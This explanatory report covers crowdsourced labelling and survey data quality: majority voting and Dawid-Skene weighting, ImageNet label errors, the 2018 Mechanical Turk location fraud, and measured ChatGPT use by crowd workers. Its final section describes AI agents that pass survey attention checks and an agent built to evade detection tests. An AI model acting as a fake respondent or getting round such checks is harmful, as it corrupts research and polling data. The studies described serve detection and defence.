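Redundancy can also cost workers money if a requester refuses to pay for answers that lose the vote. In the example with three workers, the other two are both wrong 4% of the time, so the requester would reject 4% of a worker's correct answers.

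### How many workers match one expert

*Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?* (Snow, O'Connor and colleagues, 2008) tested whether groups of Mechanical Turk workers could replace experts on five language tasks. In one task, ten workers rated each of 100 news headlines from 0 to 100 for six emotions, and also rated how positive or negative it was overall. Six experts had already rated the same headlines. Snow and colleagues measured how closely ratings followed the experts' average, then averaged the ratings of more and more workers until the result followed it as closely as a single expert's ratings did.

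Matching one expert took four workers on average across the seven ratings. Two were enough for anger, disgust and sadness, but joy took seven and surprise took nine. Even ten workers rating fear fell slightly short of one expert.

Three of the other four tasks had definite answers. In one, workers decided whether one sentence followed from another, and the majority answer from ten workers matched the experts' label 89.7% of the time. In earlier studies of parts of the same material, experts had agreed with each other 91% and 96% of the time. In another task, workers chose which meaning of "president" a passage used. The majority answer differed from the expert label on only one of 177 passages. That passage was about the Egyptian president. The expert label identified him as the head of a company, and nine of the ten workers chose another answer.

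All 21,690 answers in the study cost $25.82. Ratings of headlines cost the least, at $2.00 for 7,000. To earn $7.25 an hour at that rate, a worker would have had to enter about seven ratings a second. Requesters could afford to have several workers answer each question partly because Mechanical Turk's piece rates were low.

### Test questions

Requesters can hide test questions, which are tasks with known answers, among a worker's other tasks. This lets them measure the worker's accuracy without paying others to repeat all of that worker's tasks.

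A small number of test questions measures a worker's accuracy only roughly. Suppose a requester uses ten yes-or-no questions and requires eight correct answers. Someone who guesses has a 5.5% chance of passing, but a worker who is right 80% of the time has only a 68% chance, so the requester would turn away almost a third of such workers. With a pass mark of seven, 88% of these workers would pass, but so would 17% of the guessers.

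An expert usually has to answer the test questions first, which adds to the cost. *Crowdsourcing in Computer Vision* (2016) notes that some tasks, such as telling bird breeds apart, are so hard that a requester can't expect perfect scores even from good workers.

Drawing a box around an object takes much longer than answering yes or no, so having several people draw every box would have been expensive. For ImageNet, one worker drew each box, another checked it, and a third checked whether any object still lacked one. The two checking tasks included test questions. In a sample from ten categories, 99.2% of the boxes fitted tightly, and 97.9% of the photographs had a box for every object.

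### Weighting workers without an answer key

A simple majority vote counts careless and careful workers equally. A requester with test questions can give more weight to the workers who do well on them. Snow and colleagues did this for two of their tasks and raised accuracy by an average of 4.0 percentage points on one and 3.4 on the other.

A requester can also estimate how good each worker is without knowing any of the answers. The statisticians Dawid and Skene (1979) developed a method for this in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*. They designed it for patient records, where clinicians may differ and nobody knows the true answer. The method starts with a first guess at the correct labels, usually the majority vote. It uses these labels to estimate how often each worker is wrong, then uses those error rates to improve the labels. It repeats these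 two steps until the results stop changing.

Suppose five workers, A to E, say whether each of ten photographs contains a Burmese cat. On the first nine, A and B always vote with the majority, while C, D and E each vote against it three times. On the tenth, A and B say yes and C, D and E say no, so the first guess for that photograph is no.

| Worker | Matches the first labels | Vote on the tenth photograph | Matches the revised labels |
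|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 9 of 10 each | Yes | 10 of 10 each |
| C, D and E | 7 of 10 each | No | 6 of 10 each |

Judged against the first labels, A and B are each right 90% of the time, and C, D and E are each right 70% of the time. If yes and no are equally likely beforehand, the odds of a cat start at 1 to 1. A and B each say yes, which multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.1, or 9, each time and brings them to 81 to 1. C, D and E each say no, which divides the odds by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33, each time. The final odds are about 6.4 to 1 in favour of a cat, a probability of 86%.

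The label changes to yes. A and B now match all ten labels. The other three match only six, so their votes count for even less in the next round. No other label changes, and the process stops.

This example simplifies the method in two ways. The full version keeps the 86% probability instead of rounding it to a yes. It also estimates separate error rates for each correct answer, which allows for a worker who is good at recognising cats but bad at ruling them out. In *Testing Conventional Wisdom (of the Crowd)*, Burrell and Schoenebeck (2023) examined seven sets of real answers and found that accuracy depended on the correct answer in all of them. In a set of bird photographs, the median worker's accuracy differed by 41 percentage points between images with a certain kind of bird and images without it.

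Ipeirotis shows how a single error rate can mislead. He hired Mechanical Turk workers to sort websites into four groups, from "general audience" to pornography, and one worker marked almost every site as suitable for a general audience. If 85% of sites are suitable, someone who always gives that answer is wrong only 15% of the time. An honest worker who is wrong 20% of the time on every kind of site looks worse. Calculating a separate error rate for each kind of site reveals the difference, because the first worker gives the same answer whether or not a site is pornographic, and such answers don't help classify the sites.

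Burrell and Schoenebeck cite a 2019 comparison by Li and colleagues in which many advanced methods for combining workers' answers did no better than a simple majority vote when each item had about five or more answers.

### When workers make the same mistakes

The calculations above assume that every question has a right answer and that workers make mistakes independently. For the Dawid-Skene method, independence means that among questions with the same right answer, one worker's mistake does not make another's more likely.

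If three workers are each right 85% of the time and err independently, their majority is right 93.9% of the time. If all three instead copy their answers from the same AI model, which is also right 85% of the time, they always agree, and their majority is right only 85% of the time. The requester has paid three times for one answer, and adding two more workers who use the same model would not help.

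The Dawid-Skene method makes this problem worse because it treats agreement as evidence of accuracy, so three workers who always agree look almost perfect. If an honest worker who is right 80% of the time joins them on yes-or-no questions, she will agree with them only 71% of the time, and the method will estimate her accuracy at about that figure. A requester might then reject her work while paying the three who copied.

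Test questions would show that the copied answers are right 85% of the time, but not that they came from a model. If the requester accepts workers who score at least 80%, all three pass. Researchers have since developed ways to score workers whose answers may come from the same source.

Workers can also make the same mistakes without copying anyone, because they see the same instructions and lack the same knowledge. ImageNet workers judged one proposed category at a time, without seeing the alternatives. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) argues that this made errors from the image search unlikely to be caught, because a worker who saw a plausible photograph had little reason to reject the label. One photograph in the validation set is labeled "Saharan horned viper" but shows a sidewinder, an American snake that looks so similar that ten non-experts could easily all have made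 the same mistake.

### Errors in ImageNet's labels

In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) used software to compare ImageNet's 50,000 validation labels with a model's predictions and flag 5,440 labels as suspicious. Five Mechanical Turk workers then looked at each flagged photograph and chose the original label, the model's suggestion, both or neither. For 2,916 photographs, about 6% of the whole set, fewer than three of the five workers chose the original label alone.

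That figure left out errors the software had missed. Experts reviewed a sample of flagged and unflagged photographs, spending an average of 67 seconds on each, compared with five seconds for the workers. They found problems with 16% of the unflagged ones, which brought the estimate for the whole set to nearly 20%. That estimate includes many photographs in which the original label was correct but another label was too. Without these, the review implies that about 9% of the labels were wrong.

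The most thorough audit so far found a slightly higher error rate. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, trained seven annotators to relabel the entire validation set with suggestions from AI models. About 12% of the original labels were wrong, including 3.8% on photographs containing nothing from the 1,000 categories. A third of the photographs had more than one valid label.

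Errors were more common in difficult categories. *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024) describes a review with ecologists of 13,450 photographs, mostly of wild animals, which found that 12% of the labels were wrong, and over 90% in some categories. Volkov and colleagues cite evidence that, for such fine distinctions, one expert label is better than the average of ten from crowd workers. For headlines, by contrast, Snow and colleagues found that four workers were enough to match one expert.

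At an error rate of 12%, the competition's organisers should have found about 180 errors in their 1,500 photographs, but they found five. They may have missed mistakes that only a specialist would notice, or accepted any label that fitted something in the picture. The auditors also changed some category definitions, which affects what counts as an error. The auditors' own labels are imperfect, since none of the seven annotators was a wildlife expert and the models' suggestions may have influenced them.

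The errors matter more for comparing good models than for training one. Northcutt and colleagues found that correcting the labels hardly changed the overall ranking of 34 models. But on the photographs whose labels they had corrected, the model that best matched the original labels fell from first place to 29th, apparently because it had learned to predict some of ImageNet's mistakes.

### Disagreement without a mistake

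Some questions have no single right answer for a vote to find. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a paper on detecting sexism in Arabic, cites research in which people judged whether one sentence follows from another, one of the tasks Snow and colleagues had used. People still disagreed as researchers collected more ratings, and random mistakes could not explain all of the disagreement.

On social and political questions, disagreement can also depend on who the workers are. *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) describes judgements that vary systematically with political party, race and gender, and treats the variation as real differences of opinion. If six of ten workers say that a comment is not sexist and four say that it is, a majority vote records "not sexist" and discards the minority view. If the same four workers are often outvoted, the Dawid-Skene method will rate them as inaccurate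 and give their opinions even less weight.

Researchers have proposed several ways to keep this information. *Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation* (2026) uses "soft labels", which record how the workers were divided. The comment above would be labeled 40% sexist and 60% not sexist, and a model would learn to predict that split. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) groups workers who tend to agree with each other, so that a model can learn each group's view separately.

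Soft labels make careless work harder to spot, because an unusual answer may be a sincere opinion. *Structured Disagreement in Health-Literacy Annotation* (2026) separates a worker's reliability, meaning their consistency, from their opinions. A requester could test consistency by showing a worker the same comment twice, some time apart. This would catch someone who clicks at random, but not someone who always clicks the same button or pastes every comment into a chatbot that gives consistent answers.

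## The 2018 fraud on Mechanical Turk: accounts with false locations

Voting and test questions work only when a question has a right answer. Many requesters on Mechanical Turk were academics running surveys that asked for people's own opinions. *The shape of and solutions to the MTurk quality crisis* (Kennedy, Clifford and colleagues, 2020) cites a mid-2010s count that found that more than 40% of the studies in two leading psychology journals included an experiment run on the site. Most of these surveys were meant for people in the United States. In the summer of 2018, researchers noticed that many of the answers were nonsense and that many respondents seemed to be outside the country.

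### "Good", "nice" and a square in Buffalo

On August 7, 2018, a researcher asked a Facebook group for psychologists whether anyone else was getting more bad data, and others soon said they were. Survey software, which estimates each respondent's latitude and longitude, placed most of the bad responses in the same few locations. TurkPrime (2018), a company that sold tools for running studies on Mechanical Turk and later became CloudResearch, listed a square in Buffalo, New York, a lake in Kansas and a forest in Venezuela. Many of these respondents answered open-ended questions with "GOOD STUDY" or "NICE".

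The political scientist Ryan (2018) described the problem in *Data contamination on MTurk*. He and Yanna Krupnikov had run an experiment on political advertising that July and received 1,097 responses, 68 of them from the same spot in Buffalo. Of these 68 respondents, 47 typed "30" into a blank box for their age, and 46 of the 47 said they were male.

Other details suggested that one person or group was using several accounts. Participants watched one of two versions of a video about a fictional candidate, or no video. One response mentioned something that appeared only in a version the respondent had not been assigned. Some responses with identical text arrived at the same moment. Ryan concluded that people were using software to help fill in the surveys, and that at least 9.4% of his responses were fraudulent.

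### Bots or people abroad

Many researchers first suspected bots, programs that complete surveys without a person. The third reply in the Facebook discussion was "maybe a machine?", and a notice from the Association for Psychological Science, *Researchers Investigate Problems With MTurk Data*, also mentioned possible bots.

The repeated locations had another possible explanation. Survey software infers a respondent's location from their IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection. If someone connects through a rented remote server, the software records the server's location instead of theirs. Hundreds of people in different countries can therefore appear to be in one American city.

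TurkPrime tested this explanation by searching its records for workers who had submitted more than 80% of their tasks through such servers. According to Moss and Litman's *After the Bot Scare*, it emailed a survey invitation to the 560 it found and got more than 140 responses, then collected another 100 from other workers. Everyone in both groups passed a captcha, a test designed to stop programs, and nobody filled in a hidden form that only a program would have detected. When shown a picture of an eggplant, 89% of the workers who used remote servers called it a "brinjal", the Indian English word, while 95% of the others called it an eggplant. Most of the server users also failed a short English test that 96% of the others passed.

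TurkPrime was selling a tool that blocked these servers, so it had a commercial interest in the result. Its method may also have missed bots, because a program written to complete surveys listed on the site might not respond to an email. A captcha can show that a person was present at one point in a survey, but not that they answered every question unaided.

Kennedy and colleagues, who were not selling such a product, also found few signs of bots. They put a captcha at the end of two surveys. In the first, six respondents answered the questions but did not submit the captcha, and five of them were using remote servers. In the second, nobody dropped out at the captcha.

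It was harder to establish where the workers were. Kennedy and colleagues found that, among workers who took surveys from foreign addresses without using a server, about 18% were in Venezuela and 12% in India. The Monkey Cage's *How the Venezuelan economic crisis is undermining social science research* (2018) linked the problem to Venezuela's inflation, then heading towards one million percent, and quoted forum posts by Venezuelans who were getting around Amazon's controls. But workers who hid their location may have come from different countries than those who did not. The eggplant evidence is also inexact, since Kennedy and colleagues put the share who answered "brinjal" in TurkPrime's test at a little over half, not 89%.

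CloudResearch later held video interviews with hundreds of people, starting with those whose accounts had produced suspect data for years. Moss, in *A Front Row Seat to the Data Quality Crisis in Online Research*, recalls that the first call showed several men at computers who spoke too little English for a conversation. Moss excluded that participant and arranged another interview for the next day, where the same men appeared. The interviews are direct evidence that people ran some of these accounts, sometimes in groups. Because the company chose interviewees whose data looked suspicious, the interviews can't show how common such groups were.

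### How many responses were suspect

Estimates of the fraud depend on what researchers counted. Kennedy and colleagues counted every response from a foreign address or a remote server, whether or not the answers were good. Their count included Americans who were travelling or using a server for privacy, and they said they were not accusing everyone in it of deliberate fraud. Ryan looked for signs that one person had written several responses.

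| Survey | What counted as suspect | Share of responses |
|---|---|---|
| Ryan, July 2018 | Signs of a shared author, such as repeated text and the Buffalo location | At least 9.4% of 1,097 |
| Kennedy and colleagues, August 2018 | Foreign address or remote server | 16.7% of 576 |
| Kennedy and colleagues, September 2018 | Foreign address or remote server, including nine uncertain cases | 26.9% of 1,440 |

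Kennedy and colleagues also checked the addresses in their earlier surveys. Across 38 surveys with 24,930 respondents, the share of respondents with suspect addresses peaked at about 20% in the summer and autumn of 2018. It had already exceeded 15% in April 2015, three years before anyone reported the problem.

A suspicious IP address was a useful warning sign but did not prove that the answers were bad. The August survey included five quality checks, such as whether a respondent's age matched the year of birth they had given earlier. At least one check was failed by 2.8% of respondents with ordinary American addresses, compared with 24% of those on remote servers and 32% of those with foreign addresses. About three-quarters of the suspect respondents passed all five.

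Some respondents who connected through remote servers may have looked up answers to seem American. Respondents on these servers spent an average of 135 seconds on four questions about US politics, while those with ordinary IP addresses spent 30 seconds and answered slightly more of them correctly.

The suspect responses also made experiments less sensitive. In the August survey, people judged individuals from descriptions that differed in certain details, and the suspect respondents reacted to these details only about 28% as strongly as the others. If 17% of a sample reacts that weakly and the rest reacts fully, the average effect falls to about 88% of its true size. Kennedy and colleagues measured 87%. The loss did not change the conclusions of their experiment, but it could hide a weaker effect. Suspect responses could also seriously distort a survey about something rare, where a few random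 answers can outnumber the real cases.

Chmielewski and Kucker (2020), in *An MTurk Crisis?*, compared data they had collected before, during and after the summer of 2018, without relying on addresses. During that summer, and to some extent afterwards, more participants failed checks on their answers, a standard personality questionnaire became less reliable, and well-known findings failed to replicate. Screening out bad responses reduced these problems. The comparison confirms that data quality fell, but it can't show whether the poor answers came from people abroad or from careless participants in the United States.

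### Why the usual screens failed

Researchers usually admitted only workers with an approval rate of at least 95%. Every survey that Kennedy and colleagues audited had this requirement, but the suspect respondents still got in.

A high approval rate was weak evidence of good work because requesters rejected so little. Rejecting a survey response saved a dollar or two, and the worker might complain or leave a bad review on Turkopticon. *Comparing age differences in cognition, personality, and political orientation* points out that academics also had an ethical reason to approve poor work, since they are usually expected to pay everyone who completes a study. A worker who answered 50 of 100 surveys at random, and had one in ten of those random responses rejected, would have five rejections and still meet the 95% threshold.

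New accounts passed even more easily, because Mechanical Turk gave every worker with fewer than 100 approved tasks an approval rate of 100%. Kennedy and colleagues therefore advised researchers to also require at least 100 approved tasks. But their August survey had this requirement, and a sixth of its respondents were still suspect.

An approval rate also belonged to an account rather than a person. Amazon asked people who registered in the United States for bank and tax details, but if an honest worker later passed an account to someone else, the new user inherited its record. "Masters" status had the same weakness because Amazon awarded it based on an account's past work.

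Restricting a survey to the United States did not help much, because someone abroad could use an American account through an American server. *Online Worker Fraud and Evolving Threats to the Integrity of MTurk Data* (Dennis, Goodson and Pearson, 2018) describes two studies in which an "alarming" share of participants got past a set of standard screens this way and gave very poor answers. Dennis and colleagues point out that IP addresses were never designed to identify individuals. Tools that block known servers can help, but the researchers expected dishonest workers to find other ways around them.

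The tools for spotting remote servers also gave different results for some respondents. On the August survey, IP Hub, the service that Kennedy and colleagues preferred, matched IPVOID for 88.5% of respondents. When they ran IPVOID on the September survey, it blocked some ordinary home connections and missed some servers. Looking for repeated coordinates was no better, since 23% of the remote server users in the August survey had a unique location.

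### What attention checks detect

An attention check is a survey item meant to catch respondents who aren't reading carefully. A researcher might hide the instruction "select 'strongly agree'" in a long list of statements, or ask about something that appeared earlier in the survey. These checks can't detect a false location because they only test whether someone is reading.

Kennedy and colleagues included two such checks in their September survey. Only 31% of respondents on remote servers passed both, and only 59% of those with ordinary American addresses did. Removing everyone who failed either check would have excluded about 260 suspect respondents and about 435 others, reducing the suspect share from 26.9% to 17.3%.

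People can also fail a check by thinking about it. *Data quality in online human-subjects research* (Douglas, Ewell and Brauer, 2023) cites a study that asked people to respond to the statement "All my friends are aliens". One participant reasoned that everyone is an alien if there is life elsewhere.

Amazon tightened its controls in 2019, and suspicious addresses became less common. But in December 2020, Ryan and Krupnikov ran another survey on Mechanical Turk, this time through CloudResearch with several of its location blocks switched on. In *Fraudulent responses on Amazon Mechanical Turk*, Ryan (2020) judged 28 of the 300 responses suspicious, mostly because of their answers to open-ended questions. One person named Sunday as the most important meal of the day. Two others submitted identical answers, copied from a website, at the same time.

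These 28 respondents did very well on the multiple-choice checks. All of them picked "eggplant" from a list of names for the vegetable, 27 followed an instruction to select a particular answer, and 26 passed a similar check that required two answers. They may have seen these checks before, because researchers often reused them. They did worse when they had to write a date circled on a calendar. 61% wrote it correctly in the American order, compared with 91% of other respondents.

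Ryan then ran the 28 addresses through four services that look for suspicious connections, which together flagged only 11. Open-ended questions worked better because they took more effort to answer convincingly, but that advantage shrank once language models could write the answers. Ryan had picked out the suspicious responses by eye, so some may have come from genuine participants who were tired or confused. But as a group, the suspicious respondents also rated a well-made campaign advertisement and a poor one almost the same, while most other participants saw a large difference.

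### Comparisons with CloudResearch and Prolific

The two main alternatives for researchers who stopped relying on Mechanical Turk's own worker screening were CloudResearch, which recruited from Mechanical Turk but filtered out people it considered unreliable, and Prolific, which had its own pool of participants.

*Data quality of platforms and panels for online behavioral research* (Peer, Rothschild and colleagues, 2021) compared the platforms in two studies. Three of the five authors worked for Prolific. In September 2020, the researchers recruited about 500 people from each source without any quality filters. On Prolific, 69% passed both attention checks, compared with 46% on Mechanical Turk and 47% of the Mechanical Turk workers recruited through CloudResearch. Participants in all three groups reported a median approval rate of 98%, so approval rates could not explain the difference.

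According to Douglas and colleagues, CloudResearch's staff objected that the Prolific team had turned off CloudResearch's filters. In their second study, in March 2021, Peer and colleagues turned on CloudResearch's block on low-quality workers and required a 95% approval rate and 100 previous submissions on every platform. This time, CloudResearch and Prolific performed about equally well. To measure honesty, the researchers offered a small bonus for each number puzzle that people said they had solved, and included two puzzles with no solution.

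Douglas and colleagues received no funding from any of the platforms. They recruited about 500 people from each and counted a respondent as high-quality only if the person passed at least four of five attention checks, took at least three minutes, had an IP address and location that nobody else in the sample shared, gave no meaningless comments, and said at the end that their own data were good.

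| Measure | Mechanical Turk | CloudResearch | Prolific |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average quality score out of 7 (Peer and colleagues, second study) | 4.55 | 5.78 | 5.87 |
| Did not claim to solve either impossible puzzle (Peer and colleagues, second study) | 46% | 69% | 71% |
| High-quality respondents (Douglas and colleagues) | 26% | 62% | 68% |
| Cost per high-quality respondent (Douglas and colleagues) | $4.36 | $2.00 | $1.90 |

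Mechanical Turk was the cheapest of the three per response, but it cost more than twice as much as the other two per usable response. CloudResearch used the same marketplace, so its better results suggest that many careful workers were still there, and that a company with records of their answers across many studies could find them when a single requester could not.

The 26% figure does not mean that the other 74% were frauds. Nearly half of the Mechanical Turk sample failed because they shared a location with someone else, which can happen to honest people in the same city. Almost as many failed because they did not vouch for their own data. About 98% passed the easiest checks, such as multiplying three by four.

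One study produced a much lower estimate, finding only 2.6% of its Mechanical Turk participants usable. Cuskley and Sulik (2024), in *The burden for high quality online data collection lies with researchers*, called that result unusually low and argued that it reflected misunderstandings of how to use the site.

### What the screening cost honest workers

Most of these studies measured the harm to researchers, who lost money and sometimes an experiment. Honest workers could also lose access to tasks because they resembled the dishonest ones. In Ryan's 2018 data, 294 responses had a recorded location that appeared more than once, and only 68 of them came from the Buffalo location. Removing all 294 would have excluded many genuine participants. TurkPrime warned that its own tool for blocking repeated locations could shut out well-intentioned people who shared an internet provider or worked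 in the same library.

Kennedy and colleagues tried to limit such mistakes by warning people at the start of a survey to turn off any remote server. In a test in October 2018, their system blocked 85 of the 406 people who tried to take part. Nobody used the appeals process, and only one person complained, saying they were an American abroad. The researchers took this as a sign that they had blocked few people wrongly, though someone turned away from a small task after a minute had little reason to spend longer appealing.

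Workers could lose their accounts because of Amazon's own measures. Kauffman relied on the site as a full-time job and became an organiser with Turkopticon in 2020. In *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* (2026), she describes security rules that could ban people for sharing an IP address, including members of the same household, and suspensions caused by faulty algorithms. She does not say how many people this affected.

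Kauffman also lists mass rejections among the problems Turkopticon dealt with. If a worker had 100 approved tasks and one requester rejected six more, the worker's approval rate fell to 94%, just below the threshold most researchers used.

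## The 2023 experiment that measured workers' use of language models

Open-ended questions had exposed the suspicious respondents in Ryan's 2020 survey, but after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, workers could use it to write convincing answers in seconds. In June 2023, three researchers at EPFL, a Swiss university, tried to measure how often people on Mechanical Turk were using language models this way.

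For *Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West reran a task from a 2019 study of how information gets lost as people pass a message along. Each worker condensed the abstract of a medical research paper to about 100 words. The task paid $1, and the researchers expected it to take about four minutes, a rate of $15 an hour. A worker who needed ten minutes would earn $6 an hour, while one who gave the job to ChatGPT and finished in two would earn $30.

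### Separating ChatGPT's summaries from people's

The researchers trained a classifier, a small language model, to distinguish human writing from machine writing. Its examples of human writing were the 16 original abstracts and 128 summaries from the 2019 study, which predates ChatGPT. To get examples of machine writing, they gave ChatGPT the workers' instructions and had it summarise each abstract 20 times.

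The classifier was right 99% of the time on examples held back from training and 97% of the time on abstracts it had not seen before. GPTZero, a commercial detector for all kinds of text, identified only six of ten ChatGPT summaries. The classifier's task was easier because it only covered ChatGPT's output on one task.

The researchers then collected 48 new summaries from 44 workers and removed two duplicates. For each of the remaining 46, the classifier estimated the probability that ChatGPT had written it. This probability was above 50% for 21 summaries (46%) and above 98% for 15 (33%). The published estimate of 33 to 46% comes from these two cut-offs.

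The task page also recorded keystrokes, copying and pasting, which the classifier did not use. With the stricter cut-off, the two kinds of evidence compared as follows:

| Classifier's verdict | Worker pasted some text | Worker typed everything |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 15 | 0 |
| Human | 26 | 5 |

Pasting alone was weak evidence that a worker had used a language model, because workers pasted text into 41 of the 46 summaries. Many had pasted phrases from the abstract and rearranged them. Veselovsky and colleagues therefore measured how much of each summary matched the abstract. In 13 of the summaries with pasting, the overlap was less than 10%, so most of the pasted text had probably come from elsewhere. The classifier attributed ten of these 13 to ChatGPT.

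The classifier also labelled all five typed summaries as human, as it should if those workers wrote their own text. But five summaries is a very small sample. A classifier that wrongly flagged 20% of human summaries would still label all five as human about a third of the time.

### What the 33 to 46% refers to

This estimate is the share of summaries in one task that workers produced with AI, though people often quote it as the share of all Mechanical Turk workers who used AI. Because almost every worker wrote only one summary, it is also roughly the share of the 44 participants who used AI.

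Those 44 people had chosen the task from a list, and a worker who planned to use ChatGPT had more reason than others to pick a long writing task. The task was also unusually easy to give to a chatbot, because a worker could paste in the instructions and the abstract. Someone labelling photographs could not do the same with ChatGPT in June 2023, because it did not accept images until that September. Veselovsky and colleagues acknowledged that their result might not apply to tasks that were harder for language models.

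The range also understates the uncertainty because it reflects only the choice of cut-off. With so few summaries, the 95% confidence interval runs from 20% to 45% for the lower estimate and from 31% to 61% for the higher one.

### Asking workers to abstain, and blocking copy and paste

The researchers repeated the task in July 2023 on Prolific, which had done better than Mechanical Turk in the earlier comparisons of data quality. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) reports the results. Two of the six authors worked for Prolific.

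In the first part, workers received no instructions about AI. The version published in 2025, *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, covers 161 workers and estimates that about a third of them used a language model (33.3% by a simple count, 35.4% after correcting for the classifier's known errors). The classifier flagged 55% of the summaries from workers who had copied and pasted, compared with 9% of the others.

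In the second part, the researchers randomly divided 720 workers into nine groups. The groups differed in what the instructions said about AI and in whether the page made a chatbot harder to use. The table shows the estimated share of each group that used a language model.

| Instructions | No obstacle | Abstract shown as an image | Copy and paste blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of AI | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
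| Use your own words | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Do not use ChatGPT or other AI | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

Telling workers not to use AI reduced the estimated share who used it from 27.6% to 24.0%, and blocking copy and paste reduced it to 24.1%. With about 80 workers in each group, either drop could be due to chance. The effects are clearer when averaged across all the experimental groups: the instruction lowered use by about 6 percentage points and the block by about 7. Combining the two reduced use to 15.8%, a 43% reduction. Asking workers to use their own words had no clear effect.

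Asking workers afterwards whether they had used AI gave a poor estimate, even though the researchers promised that the answer would not affect their pay. Of the 31 workers for whom there was strong evidence of AI use, only 11 admitted it. Some of the 31 had finished faster than a person could plausibly read and type, and others had pasted text with the blank lines that ChatGPT's website added to copied text.

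Blocking copy and paste also has a cost for detection, because a requester who blocks pasting can no longer use it as evidence.

### Good summaries that resembled each other

As one measure of quality, the researchers marked the essential terms in each abstract, such as those describing the patients, the treatment and the outcome, and checked how many each summary kept. Summaries that the classifier attributed to a language model kept 40.1% of these terms, while the others kept 31.2%. A requester who judged submissions on quality alone would therefore tend to prefer the ones that broke the rules. Workers who had been told not to use AI kept fewer of the terms, possibly because they became more reluctant to reuse wording from the abstract.

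But the flagged summaries were more similar to one another than the rest were. The researchers compared summaries of the same abstract by the longest sequence of words they had in common. The similarity score was 45.6% for flagged summaries and 27.1% for the rest.

A developer who hires many people to write training data is partly paying for variety. If it hires 100 people to write one example answer each, and 35 of them use the same chatbot, it gets 65 human answers and 35 versions of an answer it could have generated itself for almost nothing. The set will contain fewer of the unusual answers that only some people would give, and a model trained on it will learn the chatbot's phrasing as the normal way to answer.

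If workers then use the new model to write the next set of examples, unusual answers become even rarer. Models get worse as a result, which researchers call "model collapse". *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* cites evidence that rare human responses are important for training capable models. Hiring more writers does not solve the problem if the same share of them use the chatbot.

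### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

By 2025, the gap between Prolific and Mechanical Turk was much wider. For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran a five-minute survey about drones and privacy in July and August 2025. They flagged anyone who both copied the survey's text and pasted in at least ten words from elsewhere, who pasted into the survey at least once per open-ended question, or who said they had used AI. They flagged 8% of the 50 people on Prolific and 83.7% of the 49 on Mechanical Turk.

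One person pasted text that included "Ask ChatGPT", the label of a button on ChatGPT's website, and deleted those words before submitting. Other cases were less certain, since someone who drafts answers in a word processor could also paste them in. The Mechanical Turk figure may also reflect a few people with many accounts, because 40.8% of that sample came from closely related IP addresses.

Xu and Malkin also tried blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk. They still suspected at least 27.5% of participants of using AI, and 29.4% gave useless responses, such as "yes" to a question that asked for an explanation. The block seems to have replaced some chatbot answers with careless human ones.

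Other estimates vary with what researchers count. In *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (2025), Zhang, Xu and Alvero asked participants directly, and 34% said they used language models for open-ended questions. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (2026) reports a pilot study on Prolific in which 45% of participants tried to copy or paste on a page with an open-ended question. This figure is best read as an upper limit on language model use, because people also copy and paste for other reasons.

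The lowest figure comes from the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, which surveyed 11,114 people from commercial online panels in November 2024. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, reports that about 1% of the answers to an open-ended question were probably written by AI. Pew's reviewers could identify only answers in an obvious chatbot style, so the true share may be higher.

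All these figures come from surveys and academic tasks. They are weak evidence about commercial annotation, where projects last longer and some vendors ban AI tools and monitor workers' screens.

### Westwood's AI agent

An AI agent can complete a whole survey itself, while a worker with a chatbot still has to open the survey and move text back and forth. In November 2025, the political scientist Sean Westwood published a test of such an agent in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. The agent passed 99.8% of standard attention checks in 6,000 trials, according to the abstract reproduced in DC Sociological Society's *An AI threat to online survey research?* (2025).

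In Kennedy and colleagues' September 2018 survey, many people with ordinary American addresses failed such checks. A researcher who excludes everyone who fails may therefore remove many people but almost no agents.

Westwood also calculated that adding between 10 and 52 fake responses, at five cents each, would have reversed the predicted result in seven close national polls before the 2024 US presidential election, according to Dartmouth's *Sean Westwood Wins PNAS Prize for AI Polling Study* (2026).

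Critics replied that Westwood had shown what an agent could do but had not measured how many were taking surveys. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, argue that an agent on a platform such as Prolific would also need an account with a credible history and would have to evade checks that compare its behaviour across many surveys. They also object that Westwood did not release the code, so others cannot test the result. One of the five authors works for Prolific and another used to advise it, but the distinction between what agents can do and how many are taking surveys is sound.

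Two studies from 2026 looked for AI agents on real platforms. Prolific funded one of them, *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, which recruited 5,200 people from ten platforms. Its automated check flagged 11 to 16% of responses on Mechanical Turk and at most 1% on every other platform. The flagged responses were poor, while the AI agents the researchers tested did better than people on most measures. This suggests that most flagged accounts were running older, simpler scripts.

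In an independent study, *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) tried 12 tests on several AI agents and 211 people who took the survey in person, then kept the five that best told the two groups apart. The most effective test checked for typing and pasting patterns that people rarely produce. Only 2.4% of the people failed any of the five tests, while every commercial agent working from simple instructions failed at least one. Across the seven survey platforms studied, the share of respondents who failed ranged from 6.0% on Prolific to 41.0% on Mechanical Turk, which the researchers reached through CloudResearch.

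The tests work partly because the people who build agents do not know what the tests are. One expert with full access to them built an agent that evaded all four tests it faced. The agent was unprofitable because each survey cost $6.23 to complete and paid $1.

| Study | What it counted | Mechanical Turk | Prolific |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veselovsky and colleagues, June and July 2023 | Summaries that a classifier attributed to a language model | 33–46% | 33–35% |
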